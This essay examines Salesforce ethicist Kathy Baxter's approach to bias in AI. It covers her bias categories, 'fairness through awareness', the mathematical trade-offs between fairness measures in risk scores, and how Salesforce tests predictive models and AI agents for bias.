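"Automation bias" usually means trusting a machine too readily. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness* (2023) has separate entries for overreliance and overcompliance, both of which concern the person using the system. A loan officer who accepts a computer's refusal without opening the file has automation bias in this sense, whatever values the software reflects. Baxter's remedy of changing the data and labels would not help that officer, who needs the time and authority to disagree.

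The two types of error don't belong on a list of biases, because any imperfect model with a cut-off will usually make both. The first unit of Salesforce's course defines bias as systematic errors that create unfair outcomes "in ways different from the intended function of the system", and the bank intends to be cautious. The gap between 45% and 12.5% in the invented example fits this definition much better. Societal bias is also an awkward fit, since a model that accurately predicts the effects of past discrimination may be working as its makers intended.

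Several of the other kinds overlap. Salesforce classifies the beauty contest as automation bias, then explains it by the lack of non-white faces in the training images, which is dataset bias. The first name "John", which predicted sales, is even harder to classify. Baxter said in the podcast that this happened because the data held far more men than women and John was the most common male name. But a surplus of men would not make a man's name predict a sale unless men had also bought at a higher rate. If sales staff had favoured men, the cause was societal bias, and the scores would then have added confirmation bias.

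The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Baxter has been a visiting AI fellow, uses a simpler scheme. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Schwartz and colleagues, sorts biases by origin. Systemic bias comes from institutional practices, such as redlining. Statistical and computational bias, which includes dataset bias and amplification, comes from unrepresentative samples and faulty processing. Human bias comes from errors of judgement by the people who design a system or act on its output.

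These categories also overlap, and "John" could involve all three. Their advantage is that each one directs attention to a different place: an institution's history, the data and model, or the people involved. The careless loan officer clearly fits under human bias, while the Trailhead module has no category for him. Baxter's list is more useful to a product team that wants concrete failures to look for, as long as the team doesn't assume that a problem fits only one category and has only one remedy.

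### Whether a short course changes anything

Salesforce's launch announcement lists what learners should be able to do after the module, and a badge shows that they finished the lessons. Neither the announcement nor the course pages give figures on what learners went on to build.

Research on a similar intervention gives some reason for doubt. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Telling some of them to consider their profession's code of ethics had no observable effect on their answers. But reading a code is a weaker intervention than 45 minutes of teaching, and answering questions about dilemmas is different from building software.

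Cowgill and colleagues studied something closer to the real task in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). About 400 AI engineers wrote programs to predict people's mathematical ability, and the researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and knowledge of AI ethics. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. This suggests the module is most likely to make a difference if it prompts learners to check who is missing from their data.

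## What Baxter says technical fixes cannot do

At the end of her 2018 article, in the part Salesforce published that April, Baxter wrote that bias in AI reflects bias in society, so building ethics into AI is "fixing the symptoms of a much larger problem". A bank that drops postal code from its model does nothing about the segregated neighbourhoods that made postal code informative. She still thought the symptoms were worth treating, because a biased system can make the larger problem worse.

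### Whether to build a system at all

In the first part of the article, which Salesforce published in March 2018, Baxter recommends social systems analysis, which starts earlier than most bias checks because it doesn't assume the system will exist. A team studies the people and institutions a system would affect, asks whether anyone should build it, and only then designs it around their needs. This can mean spending time in the affected community or taking the plan to an oversight committee.

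Her example is a Chicago police program that used AI to identify the people most at risk of involvement in gun violence. She wrote that it failed to reduce crime but led police to target certain people for arrest. She quotes Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who suggested asking residents about policing in their neighbourhood and weighing the police data against their answers. Chicago shut the program down in 2019.

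Baxter also warned against taking comfort in a low error rate. A system with a 1% error rate that screens 500,000 people would still get 5,000 of them wrong, and she wanted teams to ask who would be harmed by those mistakes.

According to Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), the company assessed facial recognition in 2017 and chose not to develop it, citing concerns about accuracy, bias and privacy. The decision came before Baxter's ethics role formally existed, and it was probably easier than withdrawing a product that customers already paid for.

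### How much bias is safe

In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Maguire (2020) quotes Baxter as saying that nobody can call a dataset or model "100% bias-free". People therefore have to agree on a safe level of bias, but she said the field had not yet found a standard way to identify bias, let alone set a threshold.

Baxter later compared the problem with food safety in Fiddler AI's *Managing the Risks of Generative AI with Kathy Baxter*, saying that regulators limit how much of a heavy metal food may contain, but nobody knows how much bias in a model is too much. One reason, she had told TechRepublic in 2023, is that AI is too varied for the kind of single limit that suits a food additive. The 80% threshold in Einstein Discovery is the closest thing Salesforce customers have to such a limit, and it covers only one kind of difference between groups.

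Baxter instead proposes setting standards for the process. She likes NIST's risk management framework, to which she contributed, because it sets out how to build and monitor a system without defining which systems are good or bad. She told Fiddler AI that a harmless result from a bad process is "sheer luck", and that a good process makes harm less likely but cannot rule it out.

But an outsider can't tell from a list of completed steps how a model treats people. Baxter partly answers this objection by asking companies to publish their findings as well as the steps they took. Her later claim in the same conversation, "We know how to do AI safely," is weaker, because it is hard to know that without knowing what level of bias is safe.

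### Incentives and regulation

Baxter told Maguire that executives have to change what they reward. Staff who earn credit for engagement and click-through rates often have reason to act against society's interests. Corpus and Koenecke's experiment with Google Search advertisements offers some support, since the campaign set to maximise clicks was the one that persistently favoured men.

Baxter doesn't think an ethics department can do this work alone. Salespeople, for example, should ask whether to sell a feature for a particular use. But when hundreds of people each handle part of a system, it can be hard to hold anyone accountable for a failure. She told Fiddler AI about a proposal from Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot, for a "chief AI test pilot" who would test a safety-critical system and personally sign off on it.

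Salesforce says its reviewers log ethical risks in the same bug tracker that engineers use for technical faults. Each risk has an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved one can delay a launch, which gives product managers a practical reason to care. Published principles may not give them one. In Salesforce's *Ethical AI Maturity Model*, Baxter says that copying a generic set of principles onto a company website is likely to be little more than "ethics washing".

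She has also argued that fairness is good for business. In Salesforce's 2022 podcast *Data Ethics and AI for Admins with Kathy Baxter and Rob Katz*, she cited a survey of 350 companies by DataRobot, which sells AI software. It found that 36% had suffered losses from AI bias, and 62% of those had lost revenue. The other 64% reported no such loss, perhaps because the bias harmed the people being assessed rather than the company. This is a good reason not to rely on the business case, and Baxter told Fiddler AI that market pressure can have an impact but "is not sufficient".

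Baxter supports regulation because technical fixes have limits. In 2020 she wanted separate rules for those who create AI, those who implement it and those who use it. The distinction matters for Einstein because Salesforce supplies the software, an admin configures the model and a sales representative decides whom to call. Tech Brew's *Salesforce's principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide* reported in July 2024 that she wanted a US federal privacy law and wanted countries to agree on the roughly 80% of AI requirements they already share. She admired the ambition of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but thought its wording needed to be more specific. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

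### Fairness through awareness

In her 2020 article for Salesforce, Baxter wrote that companies should collect sensitive data to look for unfair patterns but not base decisions on it or its proxies. She called this approach "fairness through awareness."

This could describe two different arrangements. A bank could keep race in a separate file, train its model without that data, and open the file only to compare approval rates. Or it could include race when training the model and then correct for it when scoring applicants.

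The correction could remove the gap in scores at the sales firm invented earlier to explain the "John" problem. Male leads bought at a rate of 25% and female leads at 15%, and a model that saw only job titles scored IT directors at 23 and HR directors at 17. If the firm adds gender to the training data, the model will attribute the whole difference in buying rates to gender and none to job title. The firm can then score every lead as if they were half male and half female, and everyone gets 20. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this method in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). An audit alone would have revealed the gap between men and women but not removed it.

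Baxter's loan example is ambiguous about whether a bank should train its model on sensitive data or only use the data for audits. She wrote that the bank should include race, gender and proxy variables "in their model" without making decisions based on them, which literally means training on them. But the benefit she describes comes from an audit, in which the bank notices that it is denying loans to some communities and offers them microloans instead. She was clearer on the 2022 podcast, where she said companies may let only fairness specialists see sensitive data, and use it for assessments but not for predictions. Keeping the data for audits is therefore the better interpretation, and "in their model" was probably loose wording.

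Even an audit is difficult for the lender in her example. US rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race or sex on loans other than mortgages, so a bank that wants to check its car loans for racial bias may have to estimate race from surnames and addresses.

In computer science the phrase has an older and different meaning. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues used it as the title of a 2012 paper in which they defined fairness as treating similar people similarly. Someone first has to decide how far apart any two applicants are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is then

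|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where P is each applicant's chance of approval and d is the distance between them. If two people are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

Dwork and colleagues share Baxter's view that ignoring group membership does not guarantee fairness, but they would sometimes use group membership in the decision itself. They imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's go into finance. An employer who favours finance for all applicants will miss the most talented people from the minority. To treat equally talented people alike, the employer has to take their group into account, which Baxter's rule would forbid.

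"Fairness Through Awareness" defines fairness as treating similar people similarly, but software cannot decide who counts as similar. The paper suggests that a regulator might impose the distances used to measure similarity, or a civil rights organisation might propose them.

### Could the data be misused?

In 2020, Maguire asked Baxter whether a company would end up using sensitive data to make decisions once it had collected it. The written interview does not include her answer, but she addressed this on the 2022 podcast. Her colleague Rob Katz had advised admins to collect only the data they need. A coffee shop that sends birthday offers needs the month and day, he said, and if it also stores the year, a later advertising campaign or model might discriminate by age.

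Baxter replied that leaving out birth year may not keep age out of a model, because graduation dates and years of experience also reveal it. She said the omission also makes it harder to test for bias. She accepted that some companies should collect the sensitive data if they know exactly what they will do with it and put barriers around it.

That answer is reasonable for accidental misuse but less convincing for deliberate misuse, because the company that benefits from opening the file also controls access to it. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), a study of how practitioners obtain demographic data, also raises problems of consent and questions whether private companies should infer people's demographics at all. The paper explicitly declines to recommend simply making collection easier.

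The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made similar barriers legal requirements. It lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data isn't sufficient, but they may not share that data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

### When bias is error and when it isn't

Baxter argues that "bias is error", so removing it makes AI more accurate. This is true of the lender in her example. If its model gives race more weight than income, the bank loses money both by refusing people who would have repaid and by lending to others who won't. Her claim also holds when a model performs badly for a group because the training data includes too few people from that group.

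In 2023 Baxter told TechRepublic about historical bias, which the Trailhead course calls societal bias. She was using a category from Harini Suresh and John Guttag of MIT, who note that this bias can arise even from data that is "perfectly measured and sampled".

The conflict between fairness measures from the COMPAS dispute is another problem for the claim. Chouldechova proved that the conflict exists for yes-or-no predictions, but it also affects scores. Suppose a bank gives each applicant in two groups of 100 people a score of 80 or 40, and the scores are accurate for both groups. In each group, 80% of the applicants who score 80 would repay, and 40% of those who score 40 would.

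| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 80 | 75 | 25 |
| Applicants with a score of 40 | 25 | 75 |
| Applicants who would repay | 70 | 50 |
| Average score of those who would repay | 74 | 56 |
| Average score of those who would default | 60 | 44 |
| Reliable applicants refused if the bank requires 80 | 14% | 60% |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups, yet a reliable applicant in group B is about four times as likely to be refused.

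Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that better tuning cannot remove this conflict. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, R the average score of those people and D the average score of those who would default, all as fractions. If the scores are accurate, the group's overall average must equal p:

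p = pR + (1 − p)D, and therefore D / (1 − R) = p / (1 − p)

If R and D were the same for both groups, the left side of the second equation would also be the same for both. But the right side is 70/30 for group A and 50/50 for group B. This contradiction is avoided only if the groups repay at the same rate or the score is perfect.

The bank could lower group B's refusal rate for reliable applicants to 14% by also lending to about 57 of the 75 people with lower scores. But then 48% of its borrowers in group B would default, compared with 20% in group A. Someone has to decide which inequality matters more, and "bias is error" doesn't help because neither policy is a miscalculation.

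A narrower version of Baxter's claim still holds. The low scorers in group B include 30 people who would repay and 45 who wouldn't. If the bank found information it could use to tell them apart, such as a record of rent payments, it could make its score more accurate and also narrow the gap. Her microloans might produce such information by letting people with low scores show that they repay.

### Models without columns

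Einstein Discovery can flag a field because it works on a table, with columns to mark, groups to compare and an outcome to count. A model that generates text has no such table when it answers a customer. A name, a dialect or a mention of a husband may suggest the customer's gender or ethnicity, and the output is a paragraph, not a countable outcome. Baxter told Fiddler AI that a question about a broken router has a correct answer, while a marketing email could have dozens of acceptable subject lines.

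AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering enquiries and booking calls, also make a series of decisions as they work. A tester can rebuild part of the missing table by sending an agent 1,000 identical enquiries, half signed with women's names and half with men's, and counting how many in each group it offers a call. If it offers one to 240 of the women and 320 of the men, the adverse ratio is 75%. But this test covers only one outcome and uses only names to signal gender, and it would miss a condescending reply.

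Deleting the sensitive information first is also harder. Salesforce's Trust Layer, a set of safeguards between its products and outside language models, can mask personal details in a prompt. Its main purpose is privacy, and Salesforce said in February 2025 that it had disabled masking for agents. Masking a name would still leave the user's dialect in the prompt. Baxter, who grew up in the American South, told Fiddler AI that she would once have had to change how she spoke for a chatbot to understand her. Offensive language also varies by region, so a filter trained on the Spanish spoken in the United States may miss insults used in Argentina or Spain.

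In *Generative AI* (2023), Goldman and Baxter responded to these products with five guidelines: accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability. Under safety, they ask companies to assess models for bias, explainability and robustness, and to carry out red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Under accuracy, they recommend letting customers train models on their own data and showing users where an answer came from. Training on a customer's own data can make answers more relevant, but it can also bring in that customer's past favouritism. Salesforce called the guidelines "very much a work in progress".

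In 2024 Baxter told Tech Brew that generative AI has many of the same risks as predictive AI, "but on steroids", and that the remedies are less straightforward. Giving a model the customer's own documents reduces invented answers, unless those documents are incomplete or out of date. She told Fiddler AI that if a company tests for harmful output only at the end, it will be putting "Band Aids" on one failure after another.

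Baxter also wants people to check the output. In The Female Quotient's profile, she says humans must "question, validate, and guide" it. But she told Fiddler AI that a reviewer who can't tell whether a decision is accurate or fair is only "a rubber stamp".

### What Salesforce reports about testing

Salesforce's 2025 report describes how the company looks for bias in these products. It first runs models through benchmarks, and if a model scores poorly on a measure such as bias, it tests that problem more closely. Human testers then try to provoke harmful answers, and software generates random variations on the attacks that worked.

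Salesforce added Employee Trust Testing for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. Staff from different countries and backgrounds invent characters, such as a teacher in India who switches between English and Hindi, and talk to the agent in those roles. Salesforce reports in its article on the method that testers found the agent responded inconsistently to English dialects, cultural references and statements about identity. The method can find problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but it can't show how common they are.

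One case in the 2025 report involves a tool that summarises student records for university advisers. Reviewers worried that it would repeat stereotypes from advisers' notes. The team told the model to avoid assumptions based on demographics and tested it for bias. The reviewers suggested further testing and approved the tool, but the report does not give the test results.

Salesforce reported in a filing for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that testing before launch had reduced "toxic, biased, and/or unsafe outputs" by 35% in an AI marketing feature. Because the figure combines three problems, biased outputs could have fallen by much more than 35% or not at all.

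Salesforce published its second report, the *FY26 Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report*, in 2026. The company's summary, *Trust in the Era of Agents*, highlights that it reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing features before deployment in the year to January 2026. Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* explains that an automated step sorts the cases by risk, and that the specialist testing team examines higher-risk ones "where appropriate". Neither the summary nor the stakeholder report gives the number that were tested for bias or the number that failed.

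The summary also mentions case studies from education and public services. In Salesforce's *Responsible AI in practice*, the education example is an agent that estimates which course credits a student can transfer to a new university. Reviewers found that the data could be less complete for smaller institutions, which made the estimates less accurate. Salesforce classifies this as an accuracy problem, but it is also dataset bias in Baxter's sense, because it disadvantages students from small colleges. The team replaced approximate matching of course names with structured data and told students to treat the results as estimates. Salesforce reports "more accurate credit evaluations" but does not say whether estimates for students from small colleges are now as accurate as those for other students.
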